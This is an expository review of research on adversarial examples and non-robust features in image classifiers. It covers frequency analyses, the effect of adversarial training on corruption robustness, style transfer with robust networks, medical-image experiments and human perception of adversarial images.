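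The 2019 definition already allows for this, because usefulness is an average over the data, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a challenge to the view that non-robust features help standard models. A feature that is always +1 or −1 and has a correlation of 0.3 with the label points to the wrong class on 35% of pictures. Disagreement between two networks is a rough way to find such features, since even two standard networks with different random starts will disagree on some photographs. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges, about a third of the photographs left the smaller group and a similar number entered it. This could also happen if many of these photographs lie close to a decision boundary, where almost any small change can alter the answer.

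## Is this only a special case of models using superficial correlations?

Under the 2019 definition, a feature is non-robust only relative to a perturbation budget, which in practice means tiny changes to pixel values. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought this was too narrow. In their comment, they described the MIT group's hypothesis as a special case of a principle that researchers on distribution shift already accepted. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, for example because of bad weather. According to the principle, models fail under such changes because they rely on superficial correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in new conditions.

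*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) gives an artificial example in which the position of a single pixel indicates the digit in a picture. A model can do very well by using only that pixel, but it then does badly on pictures without it.

Gilmer and Hendrycks regard adversarial examples as the worst case of distribution shift, because an attacker chooses whichever change does the most damage. They think we should expect such examples from models that also fail in fog or random noise. They conclude that research focused on tiny perturbations misses most failures and has little to do with real security, since attackers can usually make changes that people notice.

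### Learning from pictures that look grey

Their most striking evidence comes from Yin and colleagues' work on spatial frequency, which Gilmer co-authored. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, which are stripes that go from light to dark and back. Low frequencies are broad waves, such as the gradual brightening of a sky. High frequencies are narrow waves that change within a few pixels and make up fine texture and sharp edges. A high-pass filter keeps only the narrow waves. A low-pass filter keeps only the broad ones, which blurs the picture.

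Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs and tested them on photographs filtered in the same way. High-pass filtered photographs looked plain grey to people, but a network still classified over 50% of them correctly. A network trained on low-pass filtered photographs, which looked like blobs of colour, scored over 30%. Guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes would score 0.1%, and the same design scored 76.2% on unfiltered photographs.

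The high-pass result supports the MIT group and avoids some of the earlier objections. The labels are correct and no attack or older network is involved, so neither leakage nor copying can explain the accuracy. However, the result shows only that a network can learn from these faint patterns when it has nothing else. It doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses them, or that adversarial perturbations consist of them. Yin and colleagues thought a connection with the MIT group's results was likely, but did not test it. People can also see the patterns once the contrast is high enough.

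### What adversarial training gains and loses

Yin and colleagues then added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, each with an L2 norm of 4. A standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to middle and high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. When they added stronger noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

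The same pattern appears with more natural changes. CIFAR-10-C is a set of test images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low ones. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. The last column shows results for AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mix of image transformations. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C includes them.

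| Test pictures | Standard | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy across the corruptions. But another common score, which divides the errors on each corruption by the standard network's errors, was 8% worse. This score gives more weight to added errors on corruptions the standard network handled well, such as fog, where adversarial training nearly tripled the errors.

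Gilmer and Hendrycks say that adversarial training lowers accuracy in fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives those figures for the most severe contrast corruption. In the most severe fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%, a slightly larger drop, so the mistake does not weaken their argument.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points in the mildest fog, roughly as much as on unaltered pictures, so some of the loss is not due to fog. The loss grew to 32 points only as the fog thickened. The result for contrast depends on which standard network is used for comparison. The one in Ford and colleagues' study averaged 92.2% on the contrast corruption, ten points more than the one in the table, which makes the loss from adversarial training look three times as large.

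Frequency explains only part of this pattern. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Accuracy in the most severe real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if only frequency mattered. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in natural pictures.

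### Errors under random noise

Ford and colleagues supplied the other main part of the argument by asking whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close to ordinary pictures, given how often a network makes mistakes on pictures with random noise.

Suppose a classifier's boundary is a flat plane, and someone adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and in that one direction the noise also has standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy pictures cross the boundary, its distance from the original picture must be

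$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1%, this point is −2.33. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is therefore only 0.23 away.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a typical L2 size of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$. Random changes of that size cause an error only once in a hundred tries, but a change of 0.23 in the right direction always causes one. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into that direction, whereas random noise spreads over thousands of directions.

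Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. In standard networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and in networks trained on noisy pictures, most distances were close to what the formula predicts. The fit was worst for an adversarially trained network, where errors were somewhat farther away than predicted.

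They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that applies to any classifier. If the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions of a picture wrong, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those noisy versions lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A new architecture or training method can get around this limit only by lowering the error rate in noise. The theorem covers only pictures that are already noisy, so the evidence for the connection in clean pictures comes from the measurements.

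There is at least one exception, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. It resisted small perturbations, but its accuracy in random noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. It had apparently learned to turn every pixel black or white, which removes small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat.

Tiny changes can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures, and it classified 57% of photographs correctly under the most severe random noise. Its accuracy was only 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy photographs as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

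### Does "special case" take anything away?

Engstrom and colleagues agreed with much of the comment. They called the high-pass result "neat" and accepted that small perturbations are a very small part of what models should withstand. They said they were interested in whether models rely on patterns that people cannot perceive, so finding more kinds of these patterns would support their thesis.

They disagreed about how researchers before 2019 had understood failures in noise. Sensitivity to noise can come from useful non-robust features, but most researchers had taken the World 1 view that it was a defect, such as a boundary too close to the data, and had expected better models to remove it.

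This reply is convincing because the noise account describes where the errors are without explaining why the boundary is there. Two classifiers could have the same error rate in noise and the same distance to the nearest adversarial example, even if one uses Goh's mixture of signal and useless noise and the other uses his sum of faint but real signals. The shifted-label experiment can distinguish them.

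The general principle also does not cover every adversarial example. It explains failures that come from correlations in the data, but Nakkiran's perturbations exploit quirks of one network. So it was an open question whether ordinary PGD perturbations fit the principle, and the MIT group's experiments showed that they largely do.

The MIT group's explanation can therefore fairly be called a special case, which makes it less novel but doesn't weaken the evidence. The comment is a stronger objection to the word "robust", because a feature that stays predictive under every perturbation of size 0.5 may still fail in bad weather. Gilmer and Hendrycks wrote that adversarially trained models are biased towards different superficial statistics, and the fog results support this.

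### Are the perturbations mainly high-frequency?

In 2019, Yin and colleagues warned against concluding from the high-pass experiment that attacks work by changing fine detail and that a filter could stop them. PGD perturbations against their standard network contained much more high-frequency change than natural pictures do, but were spread over all frequencies. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies. The standard network was also sensitive to most lower frequencies, so an attacker could search for errors there. Yin and colleagues gave this as the reason JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, had failed as a defence.

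More recent measurements show that the answer also depends on the architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied low-pass filters to CIFAR-10 adversarial examples and gradually let higher frequencies back in. For convolutional networks, such as ResNets, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. For vision transformers and adversarially trained convolutional networks, the attack already did damage at low and middle frequencies.

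Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering can make convolutional networks less vulnerable. But even at its best, the filter left most attacked pictures misclassified, and the attacks were not designed to get past it.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found a similar difference between models in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. PGD perturbations against a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than those against a standard CIFAR-10 network, though they still had a strong middle-frequency component. So high-frequency perturbations are typical of standard convolutional networks on small images, but not of adversarial examples in general.

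Superficial correlations can also be found in an image's coarse structure (its low frequencies), not only in its fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, a 2026 paper, studied texture-recognition tasks. Even the mildest fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%, and removing low frequencies recovered up to 40%. In such tasks, a network that depends more on low frequencies could be more fragile.

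### Does adversarial training still cost robustness to natural corruptions?

Robust networks now lose much less accuracy on unaltered pictures than they did in 2019. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 fog tests scored 87.3% on such pictures. The best network from Huang and colleagues scored 95.1%, and 72.0% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They trained it on 50 million artificial pictures from an image generator and also trained it to match the generator's internal representation. Part of the earlier loss in fog came from lower accuracy overall, so that part has probably shrunk too.

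Adversarially trained models still rely on low frequencies. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) reports that they largely ignore useful high-frequency information, and the perturbations that fool them in the 2025 and 2026 studies are weighted towards lower frequencies. If this reliance caused the rest of the loss in fog, newer models should still show some of that loss.

Researchers disagree about the overall effect. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) cites studies in which robustness to attacks and robustness to common corruptions rise together, and one that found them independent. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) starts from earlier evidence that adversarial training can harm robustness to distribution shift, but finds exceptions when training uses smaller attacks. The 2019 table suggests why the studies may disagree.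 The same network did better on noise but worse in fog, so an average result depends on which corruptions it includes.

Methods other than adversarial training can also make models withstand such changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on corrupted pictures, artistic renditions, geometric patterns laid over photographs and other visible changes. It measured how often a change made a model misclassify a picture it had previously got right. This failure rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The two effects are hard to separate because larger models usually had more training data.

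The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of pictures on average, without any training against PGD. This partly supports the old expectation that better models would be less brittle, at least for changes not optimised against that specific model. Zimmerli and colleagues deliberately excluded small perturbations calculated from a model's gradient, so their results do not show whether the same improvements help against the attacks the MIT group studied.

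## Do robust models use features closer to what people see?

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns too faint for people to see, but the fog results show that the patterns the network uses instead can be superficial in other ways. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, compared robust and standard features by using them to make art.

### How style transfer works

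Neural style transfer, which Leon Gatys and colleagues introduced in 2015, repaints one picture in the style of another, for example a photograph of a library in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. A program runs both pictures through a trained image classifier and records the activations, the numbers the classifier's layers compute. Without changing the classifier, it then changes the pixels of a third picture, usually a copy of the photograph, until that picture's activations match the photograph's in content and the painting's in style.

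A layer has many channels, each of which measures one pattern at every position in the picture. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of channel $i$ at position $k$. The content loss compares these responses directly, so it matters where each pattern occurs. The style loss first turns each layer's responses into a Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

An entry is large when patterns $i$ and $j$ tend to occur in the same places. If channel $i$ responds to blue and channel $j$ to curved strokes, the entry will be large for a painting full of blue swirls, wherever they are. The program then looks for the picture $x$ that minimises

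$$\alpha\,\|F(x) - F(x_c)\|^2 + \beta \sum_l w_l\,\|G^l(x) - G^l(x_s)\|^2$$

where $x_c$ is the photograph, $x_s$ the painting, $l$ runs over the chosen layers, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $w_l$ are weights.

Neural style transfer worked well with VGG, a family of networks from 2014, and badly with the newer and more accurate ResNets. Nakano cites a Reddit thread in which gwern called VGG's advantage folklore among practitioners. People in the thread guessed that the cause was VGG's very large final layers or its lack of batch normalisation.

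### Nakano's experiment

VGG had also stood out in the MIT group's comparison of five network designs, where it learned least from perturbations made with a ResNet-50. Nakano thought the two facts might be connected. When style transfer uses a ResNet, the program may match the activations by adjusting faint patterns that mean nothing to a person, much as PGD does, so the picture looks wrong. If VGG picks up fewer of these patterns, the program has to change things that people can see.

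As Nakano noted, the comparison really shows how well each design learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. VGG could have plenty of its own.

Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues had already made other networks work by describing the picture as a sum of waves instead of pixels, and by randomly shifting, rotating and scaling it before each step. Nakano suggested that these transformations weaken non-robust features. This explanation is less certain now, because nearly all the ordinary adversarial examples in Crawford and colleagues' test survived similar changes, though their network had been trained on images with such changes.

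To test his idea, Nakano ran style transfer with a standard ResNet-50, then replaced its weights with those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and kept the rest of the code the same. He also ran a standard VGG-19 for comparison. Since each network works best with different settings, he tried a small range of settings for every picture and picked each network's best output by hand.

The robust ResNet did far better than the standard one. At first glance it matched VGG-19, but its pictures were noisier and had artefacts that became more obvious when the program started from random noise instead of the photograph. Nakano suspected that the artefacts came from the way ResNets shrink an image between layers, which would make them a separate problem from robustness.

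The improvement was large, but Nakano judged it by eye on a few pictures. He also chose the outputs himself, and nobody rated them in a blind test.

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues later tested the effect on 7,500 pairs of pictures in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021). They used AlexNet and a different method, in which a second network turns altered features back into a picture. They then used VGG-19 to measure how far each output's Gram matrices were from the painting's. The average distance was 1.694 for a standard AlexNet and 1.186 for an adversarially trained one. A system built on VGG-19 averaged 1.223 but preserved the photograph's content much better than either AlexNet.

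This supports Nakano's result with a score that does not depend on personal taste. Part of the gain may come from the step that turns features back into pictures, because Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found that robust features also made ordinary photographs easier to reconstruct.

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) also reports better style transfer from an adversarially trained ResNet-18. But its training method used the style of other images to make the perturbations, so the improvement may not be due to robustness alone.

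### Are VGG's early layers robust?

Nakano doubted that robustness explained VGG's success at style transfer. Earlier studies had found VGG only slightly more robust than ResNets, and AlexNet more robust than VGG, yet AlexNet had a poor reputation for style transfer. He concluded that adversarial training might be sufficient but not necessary for good style transfer, perhaps because it happened to cover up the real problem with ResNets.

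Engstrom and colleagues replied with new experiments, which showed that AlexNet does work if the program uses its early layers, although checkerboard patterns appear in the output. Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023) studied a related task, measuring how alike two images are, in *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*. They tested 14 network designs and found that the choice of layer mattered at least as much as the design. VGG networks without batch normalisation did best.

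Engstrom and colleagues also used different networks for the two losses. A standard ResNet worked well for the content loss, while the quality of the result depended heavily on the network used for the style loss. The content loss finding is probably weak evidence about ResNet's features. Du (2020), in *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need*, found that the content loss can be dropped with no visible effect if the program starts from the photograph, because the output then keeps the photograph's content.

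The style loss usually relies on a network's earlier layers, whereas the earlier studies had measured the robustness of its final predictions. Engstrom and colleagues therefore measured the robustness of individual layers:

$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \|f(x') - f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

Here $f$ gives the layer's output, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are pictures drawn at random, and $x'$ is any picture within a small distance of $x_1$. The numerator is how far an attack can move the layer's output on average, and the denominator is the typical distance between the outputs for two unrelated pictures. A lower ratio means a more robust layer. If an attack can move the output by 2 and unrelated pictures differ by 10, the ratio is 0.2. A ratio of 1 means a small perturbation can change the output as much as replacing the picture with an unrelated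 one.

By this measure, the first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Engstrom and colleagues ran style transfer using one layer at a time. It worked with the early layers of VGG and AlexNet but failed with their later, less robust layers. With the robust ResNet, even the last layer transferred some style.

The last-layer result is useful because early layers differ from late ones in many ways besides robustness. If style transfer depended only on using early layers, the robust ResNet's last layer should have failed too. But this is a correlation across a few layers and networks, and the researchers again judged the pictures by eye.

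### Residual connections

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, blamed the design of ResNets. The "Res" stands for residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a block's input to its output:

$$F^l = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(R(F^{l-1}) + F^{l-1}\big)$$

$R$ is the block's own calculation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The input $F^{l-1}$ has already been through a ReLU, so it is never negative. The shortcut carries large activations forward, and the block can cancel one only by producing a large negative number in the same place. Wang and colleagues argue that this tends to produce large positive numbers in other channels, which the next block must then handle. Deep layers end up with a few very large activations and many that are small or zero.

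They measured this unevenness with entropy, which is high when activations are similar and low when a few dominate. Entropy fell with depth in ResNets but stayed high in networks without shortcut connections.

Low entropy is a problem because the style loss squares its errors. Suppose a Gram matrix has one entry of 100 and 99 entries of 1. An error of 10% in the large entry adds 100 to the loss, while replacing all the others with zero adds only 99. The program therefore copies a few dominant patterns and neglects the rest, including the brush strokes.

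Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the design of networks with random weights. Removing the residual connections from a ResNet-50 greatly improved its style transfer. Further changes that made it more like VGG helped a little more, but putting the residual connections back eliminated the gains. They also varied depth, filter size, batch normalisation and other parts of the design, but concluded that residual connections were the main cause.

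They then smoothed the network's activations with a softmax function before computing the losses, without changing the network itself. This shrinks the large values and raises the small ones. For each pair of outputs, thirty people chose the one that looked more like the style image. The table shows how often they preferred the smoothed version.

| Comparison | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
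| Smoothed ResNet against ordinary ResNet | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Smoothed VGG against ordinary VGG | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| Smoothed ResNet against ordinary VGG | 66.7% | 76.7% |

Smoothing made a large difference to the ResNet but little to VGG, as expected if VGG's activations are already fairly even. People preferred the smoothed ResNet to VGG.

### Which explanation holds?

Nakano's original explanation, that VGG succeeds because it learned fewer non-robust features, now looks unlikely to be the main one. Wang and colleagues point out that VGG transfers style about as well with random weights as with trained ones, and a network with random weights has learned nothing. Du also found that an untrained VGG-19 worked almost as well as a trained one, although the result depended on how he drew the random weights. Training does add something, since simplified versions of the trained weights still did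 visibly better than random ones.

The smoothing experiment also counts against the idea. People preferred the standard ResNet's output to VGG's, even though the ResNet kept its learned weights and any non-robust features they encode.

But the results with random weights do not rule out the explanation based on robust layers. Even an untrained layer's output can be hard to change with a small perturbation, so VGG's early layers could be robust because of their design. Engstrom and colleagues reported their ratio only for trained networks.

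Residual connections can't be the whole explanation. Nakano's robust ResNet had the same connections as the standard one, yet it worked for style transfer. Adversarial training also helped AlexNet, which has no residual connections. Adversarial training might make activations more even as a side effect, but the entropies Wang and colleagues plotted came from networks with random weights, so they don't show whether it does.

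It is also unclear why smoothing works. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing*, got similar improvements just by multiplying the activations by 0.001, which Wang's group had also found to work. This leaves the activations as uneven as before in relative terms. If two activations are 1 and 11, the second is still eleven times the first after scaling. The entropy measure changes anyway because it depends on the difference between activations. It gives the larger one over 99.99% of the total before scaling and about half afterwards.

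Multiplying the activations by 0.001 divides a layer's style loss by $10^{12}$ and its content loss by $10^6$. The 2024 study gave the style loss a weight of $10^{12}$, which cancels the reduction in style loss, so some of the gain may have come from a different balance between the two losses. But Nakano had tried several settings for the standard ResNet without finding a comparable fix.

On current evidence, residual connections account for much of the gap in style transfer between VGG and ResNets. The most direct test so far has been to remove the connections and restore them. Adversarial training is a separate way to improve style transfer, and it is still unclear how it works.

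### Comparisons with human and animal vision

An untrained network can transfer style, so a model's success at style transfer is weak evidence that its features resemble what people see. A more direct test is to build a picture that produces the same activations in the model as a natural picture does, then ask people what it shows. The MIT group had rebuilt its pictures in much this way, and only those from a robust model came to look like what their labels named.

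In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise pictures generated to produce the same activations in a network as a natural image. When the activations were matched at a late stage of a standard network, people typically could not recognise the pictures at all. Other networks tended to fail on the same pictures, so the cause was often a peculiarity of the network that produced them.

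The Gram matrices used in style transfer also capture only part of how people see textures. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used the matrices from 12 standard networks to sort 5,640 pictures into 47 groups, and compared the groups with 47 classes based on human judgements. The best grouping contained only about half of the possible information about the human classes.

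VGG does not seem especially close to human vision on textures either. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, showed 51 people three textures for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. Three vision transformers predicted people's performance better than VGG-19 did.

Neither texture study tested whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human vision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested a related question by comparing networks with recordings from V4 and IT, two areas of the macaque monkey's visual cortex. Adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the monkeys' responses than other networks, but they were very similar to one another, even when their designs differed. This suggests that adversarial training leads networks to a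 common solution that the monkey's visual system does not share.

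## How far do ordinary models rely on features people cannot perceive?

The thesis that image classifiers rely on features people cannot perceive combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label.
- A network that learns only from these patterns can label new photographs better than chance.
- Networks with standard training use the patterns when they label ordinary photographs.
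- People cannot perceive the patterns.

A network trained on the shifted-label dataset did far better than chance on ordinary photographs, which supports the claims that such patterns exist and that they are enough to learn from. The high-pass photographs that look grey to people support both claims without any adversarial attack.

Neither experiment measures how much an ordinary network uses these patterns when visible cues are also useful. In both, the researchers removed the visible cues or made them misleading, so a network could do well only by using the faint ones.

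The evidence that ordinary models use features people cannot perceive is less direct than the evidence that such features exist. Attacks on an ordinary network change patterns that also help to classify new photographs, so the network at least responds to those patterns. Adversarial training discourages networks from using them, and it also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Nobody in the exchange tested what people could perceive. The researchers called the perturbations imperceptible because they kept them small and saw no change in the altered pictures.

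### Sensitivity and reliance

Engstrom and colleagues describe the choice between bugs and features as one between sensitivity and reliance. A network is sensitive to a pattern if changing the pattern can change its answer, and it relies on the pattern if the pattern helps it answer correctly on ordinary pictures. A successful attack shows that the network is sensitive to a pattern, but not that it relies on it.

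A made-up classifier shows the difference. It takes two measurements of a picture, $a$ and $b$, and computes $a + 10b$. It answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The measurement $a$ is +1 for nine in ten cats and −1 for the rest, with the signs reversed for dogs. An attack can shift $b$ by up to 0.3 but can't change $a$. The table compares three possible kinds of data.

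| Value of $b$ for cats and dogs | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with $b$ removed | Accuracy from $b$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.001 and −0.001 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.11 and −0.11 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

The attack succeeds equally well in every row. If $b$ is always 0, $b$ is useless and the weakness is a bug. If $b$ is ±0.11, the classifier relies on it for a tenth of its answers. If $b$ is ±0.001, it predicts the label perfectly and a new classifier could learn to use it, but removing it would not change any answers on ordinary inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures closely resemble this last case.

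The shifted-label experiment can rule out a useless $b$, but it can't distinguish between the other two cases. That would require removing the fragile patterns from ordinary test photographs and counting how many of the model's answers change, and nobody knows how to remove all the patterns without changing anything else.

Researchers have trained separate networks that make little use of patterns people cannot perceive, then compared their accuracy with that of ordinary networks. This measures how much a network needs those patterns to perform well, but an ordinary network may rely on them more than it needs to. For example, if ears and a texture too faint for people to see both identify cats, one network may depend entirely on the texture while another does just as well with the ears.

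### How much do medical classifiers need them?

Mouton and colleagues asked in April 2026 whether medical images contain useful non-robust features and how much accuracy depends on them. They used five datasets of small medical images from MedMNIST, covering tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound.

They first repeated the random-label experiment. For each collection, they trained a network from scratch, used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 to perturb the pictures it classified correctly, and trained a new network on the perturbed pictures. The new networks did well above chance on all five collections. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 59.2% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. An adversarially trained network was only slightly better on the same X-rays,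 at 83.7%.

Goh's objection about leakage applies here, because the experiment used random labels. A version with shifted labels would be more convincing.

Adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust features, so comparing adversarially trained networks with standard ones helps measure how much networks need those features. Balanced accuracy was about 2 to 12 percentage points lower with adversarial training across the five datasets. It fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. Some of this loss may have other causes, since adversarial training also makes networks worse at learning unusual images.

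AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced the standard networks' accuracy to at most 0.04%. Yet networks that largely avoided fragile features could reach most of the accuracy that the standard networks had before the attack. The success of an attack is therefore a poor measure of how far good performance requires such features.

The adversarially trained networks were more accurate than the standard ones on pictures with artificial noise, blur, contrast changes and other corruptions, except for chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 45.8% against 24.9% on tissue slides, and 60.9% against 27.7% on retinal scans. Mouton and colleagues attribute the standard networks' drop in accuracy to non-robust features, but they acknowledge that training on corrupted pictures might narrow the gap. They also didn't test pictures from an independent source, such as another hospital, which would be closer to the changes medical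 models have to handle in practice.

### Are they useful for anything besides classification?

All of these networks learned from labels. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels. The table shows the accuracy of all four training methods, each as a share of the same method's accuracy with the original photographs.

| Training method | Robust dataset | Non-robust dataset |
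|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Matching altered copies of a picture | 79.1% | 43.3% |
| Filling in hidden parts of a picture | 89.6% | 30.7% |
| Removing noise from a picture | 83.1% | 51.2% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the lowest share for the non-robust dataset was 7.4%, from the method that matches altered copies. This is below the 13.4% the paper gives as its worst case.

Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a mark that an attacker adds to training pictures of one class. The mark predicts the label, so a classifier can learn it, but it contains no other information about the picture.

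Part of the gap may come from how they built the pictures. For the robust dataset, they could change a starting photograph without limit, so its visible content ended up matching the label. For the non-robust dataset, they limited the change to an L2 size of 0.5, so the visible content stayed unrelated to the label. Training without labels rewards a network for representing visible content and does little to make it keep a faint pattern. The network could therefore do badly even if the pattern were informative about real photographs.

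Their attacks on networks trained by different methods avoid this problem. Adversarial examples transferred well among networks of three different designs, all trained with labels. They transferred poorly between a network trained with labels and one trained by matching altered copies, even when both had the same design. A network's training task apparently influences its fragile patterns more than its design does.

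Networks trained without labels can still rely on fragile patterns. When Li and colleagues trained them on the original photographs and attacked the resulting classifiers with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was between 0.2% and 3.4%. However, these networks were mostly vulnerable to different perturbations.

### What do people see in adversarial images?

Two months before the MIT paper, Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported eight experiments with 1,800 people. Participants learned that a machine had given each picture a surprising label, and most had to guess that label. In one experiment, they saw 48 strange patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel, and chose between AlexNet's label and a random one. They picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

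Agreement was much less impressive when people had more labels to choose from. Zhou and Firestone had mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. With 48 labels, a person could pass this test by matching the machine on only 2 of 48 pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated that about 45% of blindfolded people would also pass. The table compares the original measure with average agreement.

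| Pictures | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange patterns | 2 labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Strange patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered texture | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

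People may have done better than chance by ruling out labels for objects of the wrong colour or shape. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues varied the alternatives to the network's label for ten of the patterns. When the three alternatives were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time on average. When the alternatives also shared visible features with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. For example, the alternatives for a bright orange curve that a network had called a volcano with over 99% confidence were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People did no better than chance on the researchers' own static-like pictures.

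Most of these pictures were visibly strange, so the results provide little evidence about faint changes to ordinary photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the best-known example, a panda that a network labels "gibbon". They suggested that the reason might be the limits of human eyesight rather than how people recognise objects. Some perturbations are too small to change how a monitor displays any pixel.

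Dujmović and colleagues replied that the limits of eyesight can't be the main reason people don't use the patterns networks use, because networks often use patterns that people can see but ignore. People may fail to use a pattern because they can't see it, or because they see it and don't connect it with any object. The MIT group's term "imperceptible" does not distinguish between these two cases.

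### Can faint perturbations influence people?

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested perturbations closer to those in the Distill debate. They first briefly showed 38 people pictures with a large L-infinity budget of 32, meaning that each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People made more errors when the perturbation pushed towards the wrong answer than when the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down. But a change that large might have hidden important parts of the picture.

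Later experiments used budgets from 2 to 16 and gave people unlimited time. In one, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph, for example an omelette that the attack had pushed towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. They were asked in some blocks of trials which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. The same pair appeared with both questions, so a general preference for the sharper picture could not explain the result.

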